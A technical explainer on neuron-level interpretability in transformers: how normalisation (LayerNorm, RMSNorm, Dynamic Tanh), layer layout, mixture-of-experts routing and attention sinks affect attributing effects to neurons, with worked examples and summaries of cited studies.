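Heimersheim argues that holding the scale constant probably does not hide important behaviour, since GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm. But fine-tuning can lead a model to abandon a mechanism or replace it with another, so the fine-tuned model's success does not show that the original did not use the scale. Heimersheim acknowledges that the original fails with constant scales and that findings from the altered model may not transfer to it.

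As a direct test, Baroni and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They found the same top three in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. The three models' unembedding matrices also had similar null spaces. Judging by the weights alone, the mechanism would seem to have survived.

In the original model, fixing all three neurons at their average activations lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3 per cent while changing the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed, because the neurons still lengthen the residual stream but the model no longer divides by its length. The neurons' effect was also weaker in the control, so ordinary fine-tuning had also altered this part of the model.

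The model without LayerNorm was also more confident than the original. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original figure as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

The loss of these three neurons cannot account for the whole change, because entropy fell by nearly 12 per cent, several times the effect of disabling them in the original. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons in the control brought its entropy down to that of the model without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained. In GPT-2 XL, removing LayerNorm changed both measures in the same direction but by much less. Entropy fell from 2.396 in the original to 2.381, and the calibration error rose from 0.022 to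 0.025. Extra training alone lowered the entropy further, to 2.358 in the control, but left the calibration error at 0.022. On average text, GPT-2 XL is therefore only slightly more overconfident without LayerNorm, despite the three texts on which it failed.

Removing LayerNorm has other side effects, including a much shorter vector at the first position and somewhat weaker attention sinks. A model without LayerNorm is useful for finding circuits because, once the attention weights are known, the contributions to each neuron add up exactly. A researcher can then use activation patching to test whether a circuit also exists in the original model, since patching runs the real normalisation and needs no assumption about the scale.

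### Dynamic Tanh

Another way to avoid the shared divisor is to train a model without normalisation from the start. In 2025, Jiachen Zhu and colleagues proposed Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalisation with the function tanh(αxᵢ), applied separately to each coordinate xᵢ of the stream, where α is a trained number. Models that use it perform about as well as models with normalisation in several settings.

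In the two-dimensional example, a neuron that reads the first coordinate would receive tanh(3α) from both (3, 4) and (3, 12), which is about 0.91 when α = 0.5. The head that wrote (0, 8) no longer affects the neuron, because tanh acts on each coordinate separately.

However, the effects of contributions to the same coordinate no longer sum. If another head adds (3, 0), the neuron's input rises from tanh(1.5) = 0.91 to tanh(3) = 0.995, so the second head adds only 0.09, although the same contribution produces 0.91 by itself. The credit each head gets therefore depends on which one a researcher counts first. The function also cannot be folded into the weights, so Baroni and colleagues prefer a linear replacement for interpretability.

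Dynamic Tanh would also make the stream's coordinates a privileged basis, as neurons are, so they might be worth studying one by one. Once RMSNorm's gains are folded into the weights, rotating the stream and the weights together doesn't change the model's output, because rotation preserves length. Dynamic Tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so the same rotation would generally change the output.

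### Attempts to remove RMSNorm

Most recent open models use RMSNorm, so the GPT-2 results are useful for them only if the method also works with RMSNorm. The algebra allows this, since RMSNorm is LayerNorm without the mean subtraction and the bias, but the evidence comes mostly from very small models.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phase out RMSNorm during training. Their replacement, TaperNorm, mixes normalisation with a fixed rescaling:

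TaperNorm(x) = g(γ ⊙ x/r) + (1 − g)c(γ̃ ⊙ x)

The gate g starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls gradually to 0. The constant c makes the two terms match as closely as possible at the start of the change, and γ̃ is a second trained gain. When g reaches 0, the division is gone, and cγ̃ can be folded into the neuron's reading weights. All the layers change together, which would have broken GPT-2 in Heimersheim's procedure. It works here, probably because the change is gradual.

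They trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters, with RoPE and SwiGLU as in Llama, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Removing RMSNorm from every layer but keeping it before the unembedding raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. Removing the final RMSNorm as well raised the loss by 0.8 to 1.8 per cent, excluding one failed run from the average.

The final normalisation was harder to remove because it prevents the model from lowering its loss just by enlarging its logits. If the correct token already has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes that token more probable. For example, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) reduces the loss on the first token from 0.41 to 0.14. With a final RMSNorm, the model cannot enlarge its logits by lengthening the stream vector, because the division cancels the extra length. Without the final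 normalisation, Kanavalau and colleagues saw the logits grow rapidly during training, until they added a penalty that held the stream near a fixed size. The penalty resembles the auxiliary loss used for GPT-2.

Keeping only the final normalisation could be a useful compromise for studying neurons. The input to every feed-forward neuron would be an exact sum, apart from the effects of attention, and entropy neurons could still work at the output. But direct logit attribution would remain approximate.

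In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with LeakyReLU neurons and a version of softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention, then removed all 25 LayerNorms. The model's loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087, although the removal involved 5,000 extra training steps, which may have offset some of the increase.

Without final normalisation, each logit is a linear function of the last stream vector, so it is simple to bound how much a change in the stream can affect the logits. If every coordinate of the stream changes by at most δ, the difference between two tokens' logits changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute differences between their unembedding weights. If the original logit difference is larger than this bound, the model's choice between the two tokens cannot change. Somani used such bounds in a formal proof that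 a small circuit for closing quotation marks works on 1,280 specific prompts. The circuit contained a hand-installed attention rule and retrained output weights, so the proof applies to a constructed model rather than to an ordinary GPT-2.

No one appears to have published a comparable removal from a large pretrained RMSNorm model such as Llama 3 or Qwen 3. Researchers still rely on the fixed-scale approximation for these models, and the entropy neurons in Llama 2 and Gemma show that it can fail in RMSNorm models too. Researchers can test the approximation for a given component by removing that component twice, once with the scale held at its recorded value and once with the scale recomputed. If the two results differ widely, the component acts partly through normalisation, and its fixed-scale contribution is a poor measure of its effect.

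## Where in the block a neuron reads: normalisation placement, parallel layers and experts

Models differ in where they place normalisation within a layer, and this determines whether the residual stream is still a sum of component outputs. Parallel blocks and mixture-of-experts layers affect a neuron's input more directly, the first by leaving out the attention output from the neuron's own layer and the second by giving the neuron only some of the tokens.

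### Normalisation before, after or on both sides

In a pre-norm model, each layer updates the stream x in two steps, where Attn and FF are the attention and feed-forward sublayers:

x′ = x + Attn(Norm(x)),  x″ = x′ + FF(Norm(x′))

A post-norm model, such as BERT, normalises the stream after each addition:

x′ = Norm(x + Attn(x)),  x″ = Norm(x′ + FF(x′))

In both pre-norm and post-norm models, a feed-forward neuron reads the normalised sum of the stream and the attention output, so its pre-activation has the same formula. But a pre-norm model carries the sum forward without normalising it, so its final stream is the token embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers. Direct logit attribution therefore needs only one recorded scale per position, that of the final normalisation.

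In a post-norm model, an early component's output passes through every later normalisation. Suppose that all gains are 1 and that each sublayer raises the stream's root mean square from 1 to 1.25 before normalisation returns it to 1. Twelve normalisations then shrink the component's output to 7 per cent of its original size. A researcher can treat the recorded scales as constants, but this approximation can fail at many points instead of one. Folding the gains into the next sublayer's weights doesn't fully work either, because the stream also carries the vector past that sublayer with the gains already applied.

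Some newer models normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output, while OLMo 2 normalises only the output. The table gives the feed-forward step for each design.

| Design | Feed-forward step | Is the stream a plain sum? | Scales that direct logit attribution needs for a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | x′ + FF(Norm(x′)) | Yes | Final normalisation |
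| Post-norm | Norm(x′ + FF(x′)) | No | Every normalisation from that layer on |
| Input and output (Gemma 2) | x′ + Norm(FF(Norm(x′))) | Yes, of normalised outputs | Its layer's output and the final normalisation |
| Output only (OLMo 2) | x′ + Norm(FF(x′)) | Yes, of normalised outputs | Its layer's output and the final normalisation |

With output normalisation, the amount a neuron adds to the stream depends on the other neurons in its layer. With the numbers from the earlier RMSNorm example, a neuron that writes (3, 0) adds 0.85 to the first coordinate if the rest of the layer writes (0, 4), but only 0.34 if the rest writes (0, 12). Disabling a neuron can therefore increase the amount that every other neuron in the layer adds. The layer also writes a vector of about the same length even when most of its neurons are nearly inactive, so weak activations affect the stream more than their size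 suggests.

OLMo 2 has an advantage for studying neurons because they read the unnormalised residual stream, so earlier components' contributions to a neuron's input add up exactly. Researchers need to approximate the normalisation scale as fixed only when they analyse what the neuron writes.

### The post-norm model in the OPT family

Voita and colleagues found that the 350M model in Meta's OPT family, the only one with post-norm, had no dead neurons, although the other models had many in their early layers. Many early-layer neurons in the other models also respond to only a few tokens or short phrases, a pattern the 350M model lacked. It did have positional neurons. Voita and colleagues attribute the contrast to normalisation placement and conclude that such seemingly minor details can strongly affect how interpretable a model's components are.

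Size is unlikely to explain the contrast, because both the smaller 125M model and the larger ones show the usual pattern. The models also share their activation function and type of position embedding. Another difference in the 350M model's published configuration is that its token embeddings have only 512 dimensions, which a trained matrix expands to the stream's 1,024. In the other OPT models, the embeddings are as wide as the stream.

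The narrow embeddings could explain part of the result. A neuron can detect a single token only if that token's embedding stands out from the others in some direction, which is harder with 512 dimensions than with the 125M model's 768. The position embeddings have the full 1,024 dimensions, which would be consistent with positional neurons surviving. This explanation is also untested, and it accounts less well for the absence of dead neurons.

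The 350M model shows that dead neurons and token detectors are not inevitable in a ReLU model of this size, but we cannot identify the cause from it. Testing the effect of normalisation placement would require training two models that differ only in that respect. Voita and colleagues trained matched 125M models to study position embeddings but did not do the same for normalisation.

### How surrounding layers weaken feed-forward effects

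A neuron's output reaches the rest of the model only after the residual connection adds it to the stream and a normalisation rescales the sum. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2023) measured how much of the feed-forward layer's effect survives these steps. The study covered eleven post-norm models that fill in masked words (nine versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa) and two pre-norm models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (125 million). The texts were 992 Wikipedia excerpts and 872 sentences from a sentiment dataset.

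One kind of attention map is broader than the usual table of attention weights. Each entry measures the length of the part of the vector at position i that comes from token j. A feed-forward layer does not move information between positions, but it can change how much each token contributes to a vector that attention has already mixed.

To divide a neuron's activation among the tokens, Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients, starting from zero. If the tokens contribute z₁, z₂ and so on to a pre-activation s, and the activation function g satisfies g(0) = 0, the method reduces to

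share of token j = zⱼ · g(s)/s

The method multiplies each token's contribution by the same factor to get its share of the neuron's activation. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, its activation is 2 and their shares are also 3 and −1. If the second token contributes −4 instead, the activation and both shares are zero. The method therefore gives a token no credit for switching a neuron off.

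They then measured how much the maps changed at each step as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the maps before and after the step. A value of 0 means the order of the contributions stayed the same.

| Measurement | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from the feed-forward layer | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Same, without the 1% of dimensions with the lowest gains | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Average change from normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

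The residual connection and the next normalisation brought the map much closer again to its state before the feed-forward layer. One reason is that in most layers the stream vector was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output added to it. The other is that the feed-forward output had very large values in a few dimensions, and the next normalisation tended to have small gains in those dimensions. Leaving out 1 per cent of the dimensions, about 8 of 768, removed most of the feed-forward layer's measured effect.

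The cancellation affects later layers differently in BERT and GPT-2. In BERT, the normalisation rescales the stream, so every later layer receives the reduced values. In GPT-2, Kobayashi and colleagues studied the normalisation before the next layer's attention, which affects only what that attention sublayer reads. The stream keeps the full feed-forward output, and later neurons read it through other gains. A small effect on the next attention sublayer therefore doesn't show that a GPT-2 neuron is unimportant. The maps also measure the size of contributions, not whether the model's predictions depend on them.

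Feed-forward layers tended to amplify certain kinds of token pairs. One of the team labelled the 50 most amplified pairs in each layer of BERT-base and GPT-2, and many were parts of the same word, words in a fixed expression or repetitions of the same token. In BERT, amplification correlated only weakly with how often the two tokens occur together (correlations of 0.06 to 0.14).

### Parallel blocks

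GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia compute attention and the feed-forward layer from the same stream and add both results at once. Black and colleagues give the update for GPT-NeoX-20B as

x″ = x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

The main reason for this layout is efficiency. When a model is split across several processors, they combine their results once per layer instead of twice. In an earlier codebase, this increased training throughput by 15 per cent, with similar loss early in training.

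GPT-J uses a single LayerNorm for both sublayers. Black and colleagues intended to do the same but accidentally gave each sublayer its own, and noticed too late to restart training. The difference did not affect performance in small follow-up experiments. This is expected because both LayerNorms take the same input vector, so they subtract the same mean and divide by the same scale. Only their gains and biases differ, and these can be folded into the weights that follow.

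The parallel layout has a larger effect on what a neuron can detect. In the first worked example, a ReLU neuron's pre-activation totalled 1, including a contribution of 1 from attention. In a parallel block, the neuron would not receive its own layer's attention output, so its pre-activation and output would both be 0. A neuron with the same weights in the next layer could still read that attention output from the residual stream.

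A first-layer neuron in GPT-NeoX-20B reads only the embedding of the current token, since RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream. Its activation is the same wherever the token occurs, so a researcher can tabulate its activations for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, including the exact LayerNorm scale for each. Unlike first-layer neurons in GPT-2, those in GPT-NeoX-20B cannot respond to a two-word phrase or to position.

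Circuits that need attention followed by a feed-forward step take more layers in a parallel model than in a sequential one. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit of Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, a neuron depends on a word that an attention head has copied. The head and the neuron can be in the same layer of a sequential model, but in a parallel model the neuron must be at least one layer later. A chain of four steps (attention, feed-forward, attention, feed-forward) fits into two sequential layers but needs four parallel ones. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 44 parallel layers, allows at most 44 successive steps, compared with 88 in a sequential model of the same depth. The layer number at which a mechanism appears is therefore not directly comparable between Pythia (parallel) and GPT-2 (sequential).

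The layout also changes activation patching. In sequential models, the residual stream can be patched between attention and the feed-forward layer, which affects neurons in the same layer. Parallel models have no such patching site, and patching a head's output in layer 5 can affect neurons only from layer 6 onwards. A search for connections between components in a parallel model should therefore leave out links from heads to neurons in the same layer. Code written for GPT-2 that assumes these links exist would produce meaningless results on Pythia.

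### Neurons inside experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, which keeps computation low as the model grows. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on one public index all used this design at the time.

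A router, usually a single trained matrix R, multiplies the layer's input h to produce one score per expert. The model selects the experts with the highest scores and converts the scores into weights gᵢ, which are zero for all other experts. The layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + … + g_N E_N(h)

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. The model adds y to the stream as usual. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) gives the ordinary pre-norm update with the expert layer in place of the feed-forward layer. A neuron with activation a and output weights u in expert i therefore writes gᵢau. Direct logit attribution works as before if it includes the factor gᵢ.

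In a mixture-of-experts model, how often a neuron fires depends partly on the router. The open model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts per layer and selects 8 for each token, so an expert receives 12.5 per cent of tokens on average. If a neuron fires on 40 per cent of the tokens that reach such an expert, it fires on about 5 per cent of all tokens. A neuron that never fires in a sample may be dead, or its expert may have received few tokens. A neuron can also seem to respond to position only because the router sends tokens from the start of a text to its expert. Reporting both how often the router selects the expert and how often the neuron fires when it does would separate these cases.

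Patching an activation can also change which experts the model uses. Suppose the lowest-scoring selected expert scores 2.0 and the highest-scoring rejected expert scores 1.9. A patch that raises the rejected expert's score by 0.2 replaces one expert with the other, so a different group of neurons writes to the residual stream. Attribution patching predicts no contribution from these neurons, because the gradient passes only through selected experts. To see how much of the effect comes from switching, one could run the patch with the original experts held fixed and again with routing recomputed.

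Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. Their neurons can be analysed like those in a dense model, which has a single feed-forward layer per block. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) ranked neurons by their importance for factual knowledge and found about 75 per cent of the top 100 in shared experts, compared with 62 per cent of the top 300. The rest were in routed experts.

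### Are expert neurons easier to interpret?

Neurons in an expert could respond to fewer unrelated kinds of token than neurons in a dense layer, because the router has already sorted the tokens. For example, a neuron that responds to both legal and cooking terms will detect only legal terms if the router never sends its expert any cooking terms.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied this idea in toy models that compress and reconstruct a list of features. With 20 features, a dense model with six hidden dimensions represented 10 of them, and a model with three experts of two dimensions each represented 8. Any two features could interfere in the dense model, but only features in the same expert could interfere in the model with experts. Models with more experts had less superposition at the same total size, although the dense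 model reconstructed its input slightly better. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that less superposition does not mean that each neuron represents one feature, because features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with neurons.

In the largest test on real models, *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as verbs, digits, function calls and LaTeX superscripts. For each concept, they trained probes to detect it from the activations of k neurons, with k from 1 to 64. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected and has a maximum of 1.

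Single neurons in experts often came close to the maximum score, while dense models usually needed several neurons to do so. OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, even though OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that select a smaller fraction of their experts scored higher. For example, Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8 experts, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128.

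However, the method favours experts, partly because Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer and expert for each concept. At k = 1, each result is the best of 1,024 single-neuron probes in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but of only 32 in OLMo-7B.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. The full set of 5,000 tokens for each concept was half positive and half negative, but they do not report rebalancing the tokens that each expert received. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens are positive, a probe that always predicts positive gets an F1 of 0.95 without using the neuron, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set.

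The test sets were also smaller for experts. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 300 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 80 for testing. Models with more experts have more candidates and smaller test sets, so the apparent benefit of sparser routing could come partly from the method. A stricter test would score each neuron on all tokens and count its activation as zero whenever the router does not select its expert.

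The results still support the limited conclusion that, among the tokens an expert receives, one of its neurons often separates a simple concept well. They do not show that the average expert neuron has one meaning, because probing identified the best neuron for each concept rather than everything a given neuron responds to.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model designed to increase the advantage. It enforces sparse activations within each expert and routes tokens to the experts whose activations are sparsest. The paper reports lower perplexity than GPT-2 and better interpretability than sparse autoencoders, on chess and ordinary text.

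### Whole experts as units

Herbst and colleagues also treated the whole expert as a unit. For each of hundreds of experts, they collected the texts on which it wrote most strongly to the stream and asked a language model to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model used the description to predict whether the expert was active in each of 20 new examples, and it was active in half of them. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. They often named a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than a subject such as mathematics.

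Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) retested this procedure under harder conditions in *RouterInterp*. They asked when the router selects an expert at all, not only when the expert writes strongly, and used 15 positive and 85 negative examples. Their own method finds the sparse autoencoder features that best predict the router's choice, then uses examples of those features to describe the expert. The table gives average F1 scores.

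| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the expert is active | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Procedure of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The two tests measure different things, so the lower scores do not refute the original ones. Always predicting that the expert is active would have scored 0.67 on the original balanced test. A description can also fit the texts where an expert is most active but miss many of its other uses, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found for single neurons.

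Lasy and colleagues found direct evidence that experts have many uses. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted the descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment would give about 16.6, and an expert with a single subject would have all its features in one group. Experts are thus more coherent than chance but far from single-purpose; one, for example, responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

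They suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. Training also penalises uneven use of experts, which pushes the router to spread tokens on one subject across several of them. If this account is right, a neuron in such an expert could still mean different things in code and in recipes, even though the router filters its input.

Herbst and colleagues tested 30 OLMoE experts for an effect on the output. They wrote prompts to match each expert's description and used direct logit attribution to rank the layer's experts by their contribution to an expected word. The matching expert was usually first or among the top eight. But OLMoE selects eight experts and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the model left the expert out in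 80 per cent of cases, while random selection would leave it out in 87.5 per cent. The first-place rankings and the regular selection on matching prompts are therefore better evidence for the descriptions than the comparison with other prompts.

### What the router reads

A router with 32 experts computes 32 dot products, so its scores depend on at most 32 independent directions of its input. Ye and colleagues used this to split the input into a visible part, which determines the scores, and an orthogonal invisible part, which the router's matrix maps to zero. The split is exact for the vector that the router multiplies. If one splits the stream before normalisation instead, the invisible part still affects the normalisation scale. This changes all the scores by the same factor, which preserves their order in a router without a bias but can alter the weights gᵢ.

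In six models, probes trained on the visible part predicted the top-scoring expert in the same layer about 99 per cent of the time, but the one in the next layer only about 35 per cent of the time. Probes trained on the invisible part predicted the same layer's top-scoring expert about 67 per cent of the time, although this part cannot affect the router's choice. The two parts are correlated, so a successful probe does not show which information the router uses. Information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mainly in the invisible part.

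Ye and colleagues argue that the sequence of experts a token passes through has a clearer meaning than any single expert. In gpt-oss-20b, they took tokens from English, Chinese and Spanish texts and grouped those that had the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained the word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths when they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

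A path through nine layers with 32 experts each has about 35 trillion possible values, so tokens that share one are likely to be similar in some way. To find out how, Ye and colleagues clustered the visible part, the invisible part and the full vector separately. Automated scoring rated at least 95 per cent of the groups interpretable in all three cases. But ten tokens from one group included on average 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the invisible part and 1.4 for the full vector. The visible part therefore groups tokens more by role than by spelling.

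Other results suggest that routing is harder to interpret over whole texts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that because routers are linear, they send tokens with similar input vectors to similar experts, so explaining specialisation is at least as hard as explaining the geometry of those vectors. In deeper layers, unrelated texts activated nearly the same experts, especially in models trained for reasoning. Single tokens can follow distinctive paths even when a text's overall use of experts reveals little about its subject. To interpret a neuron inside an expert, it is therefore most useful to record the context of each token that reaches it and the router's weight for that token.

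## Attention sinks and very large activations

In most language models, the first token's residual stream vector grows far longer than the others within a few layers, and many attention heads put most of their attention on that token regardless of the text. A token that draws attention this way is called an attention sink, and the few huge coordinates that make its vector so long are called massive activations. As a result, researchers often have to treat the first token separately. Song and Zhong left it out of their averages, and Heimersheim used a separate constant for it when removing LayerNorm from GPT-2.

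In Llama 3.2 3B, the BOS token's vector grows suddenly in the early layers. Ruscio and colleagues measured a length of 1.1 for its embedding, 20 after the first layer and 594 after the sixth. The vector stays at roughly that length through the middle of the model and shrinks to 248 after the last layer.

Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that very large activations occur in only a few coordinates, which are always the same within a model. They count an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest reached about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The tokens that have massive activations vary between models. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first token has them. Llama 2 7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mistral 7B and Phi-2 have them at other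 punctuation and at some words with little meaning, such as "and".

Setting the four massive activations in an early layer of Llama 2 7B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47. The model depends on these activations but hardly uses their variation between texts, so they work like a fixed bias.

### How a sink forms

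The explanation starts with the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. The head therefore always writes a weighted average of the value vectors, even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. To write very little, it must give most of its attention to a token with a short value vector. For example, if a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the rest to tokens whose value vectors have length 1, the average has a length of at most 0.19.

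*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B were much shorter than those of other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined a Gemma 7B head that detects apostrophes and attends by default to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The BOS token had the shortest value vector, while the apostrophe had the longest.

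A head also needs a reliable way to pick out the harmless token. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models provide one:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to its normalised vector in every text. This turns the vector towards a particular direction s. Full stops and line breaks can follow a similar path because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.
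2. An early feed-forward layer (the second layer's, in Llama 2 7B) amplifies this direction. SwiGLU multiplies two readings of its input, and a few hidden units in this layer have nearly parallel weights for both readings. For these tokens, the layer therefore writes approximately λₖ(s · x̂)² to coordinate k, where x̂ is the normalised input and λₖ is very large for a few coordinates. A token with ten times as large a component along s gets a hundred times as large an output.
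3. The residual stream carries the huge values forward until one or more late layers write similar values with the opposite sign.
4. In between, each attention layer normalises the vector before reading it. The huge coordinates dominate the normalisation scale, which shrinks all the others to almost nothing.
5. The result is nearly the same vector every time, so each head computes nearly the same key from it. A head becomes a sink head if its queries point closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

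A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose two tokens have the stream vectors (1000, 500, 2, −1) and (1000, 500, −3, 4). RMSNorm divides both by about 559, giving approximately (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0) and (1.79, 0.89, −0.01, 0.01), which almost eliminates the differences between them. An ordinary token's vector of (1, 0.5, 2, −1) becomes (0.8, 0.4, 1.6, −0.8), so the last two coordinates are still large enough to distinguish it from other tokens.

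Normalisation removes the vector's unusual length before attention is computed, so the high attention score comes from the vector's direction. Gu and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's keys were shorter than average but formed much smaller angles with the queries.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B the sink tokens together contributed almost the same vector to the attention output at every position. For a feed-forward neuron that receives this output, this contribution works much like an extra bias.

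### Which parts of the architecture are necessary

The steps above describe trained models but do not show that sinks need every step. Shangwen Sun and colleagues therefore trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that place a large part of their attention on the first token.

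| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: RMSNorm on sublayer inputs, SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm on sublayer outputs as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| RMSNorm on sublayer outputs, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward layers | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
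| Attention layers instead of feed-forward layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Changing the normalisation cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 40, but the attention sinks remained. Normalising each sublayer's output limits how much a layer can add to the residual stream at once. Dynamic Tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so a huge coordinate cannot shrink the others and producing one is less useful. The Dynamic Tanh model still used the first token as its sink, through a different mechanism that the study did not identify.

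Very large activations do not require feed-forward layers either. SwiGLU and GELU layers can produce them in a single step, while models with only linear or attention layers build up smaller ones over several layers.

Small differences in the sink ratio mean little here, because training settings also affect it. Doubling the baseline's training data raised the ratio from 46.0 to 63.3 per cent. Attention head size had a clearer effect. With the total size of the heads held constant, 512 heads of dimension 8 gave a sink ratio of 11.0 per cent, while 32 heads of dimension 128 gave 46.0 per cent. Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

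Gu and colleagues reached similar conclusions with models of about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared with every position encoding they tried, in 18 per cent of heads with RoPE, 20 per cent with NoPE, 21 per cent with ALiBi and 33 per cent with learned absolute embeddings. They also appeared in a post-norm model (14 per cent), where the massive activations existed only before each normalisation. The sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and did not appear when there was too little training data. If every training sequence had the same token in second or third place, the sink moved there.

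GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm still has attention sinks, although its first token's vector never becomes very large. Baroni and colleagues found that in the ordinary model, the length of this vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, which they attribute to attention. Without LayerNorm, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, but the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention falls only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent.

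The shorter vector is hard to attribute to removing LayerNorm alone, because the fine-tuning also penalised differences in vector length. Baroni and colleagues also saw the vector shorten in runs without this penalty, which suggests that the penalty strengthens the effect but does not cause it.

The smaller fall in the sink rate shows that most sinks can persist without normalisation or an unusually long vector. GPT-2 had already learned its sinks with LayerNorm, so the result does not show that sinks would form under these conditions. Part of the fall could come from the extra training, since the comparison is with the original model rather than the control. The Dynamic Tanh model is better evidence that sinks can form without normalisation, because it never had a shared divisor. Normalisation seems to explain why sinks and massive activations usually occur together, rather than why sinks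 exist.

### Attention designs that remove the sink

If sinks exist because a head cannot otherwise write almost nothing, giving heads another way to do so should remove them. One way is to add a trained key k* with a value of zero to each head. The weight on an ordinary token j then becomes

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ*) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

where sᵢⱼ is the usual score and sᵢ* is the score between the query and k*. The weights on the actual tokens can now sum to less than one, and the rest of the attention adds nothing to the output.

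Gu and colleagues trained a model with an extra key in each attention head, paired with a value vector of zero. The extra key became the sink in 73 per cent of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any, and the massive activations disappeared. The loss was almost unchanged, at 3.72 compared with 3.73 without the extra key. Adding an extra value without a key made little difference. They then replaced the zero vector with fixed, non-zero vectors of increasing length, and with the longest ones the sink returned to the first token. This supports the idea that a sink must have little effect on a head's output, since a long value vector would change the output whenever the head attended to it.

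Mingjie Sun and colleagues had earlier removed massive activations from a small GPT-2 model by giving each attention head a trained key and a trained value. Placing a trained token at the start of every text did not remove them. The token passes through the layers like any other, and in the version Gu and colleagues trained, it developed massive activations itself.

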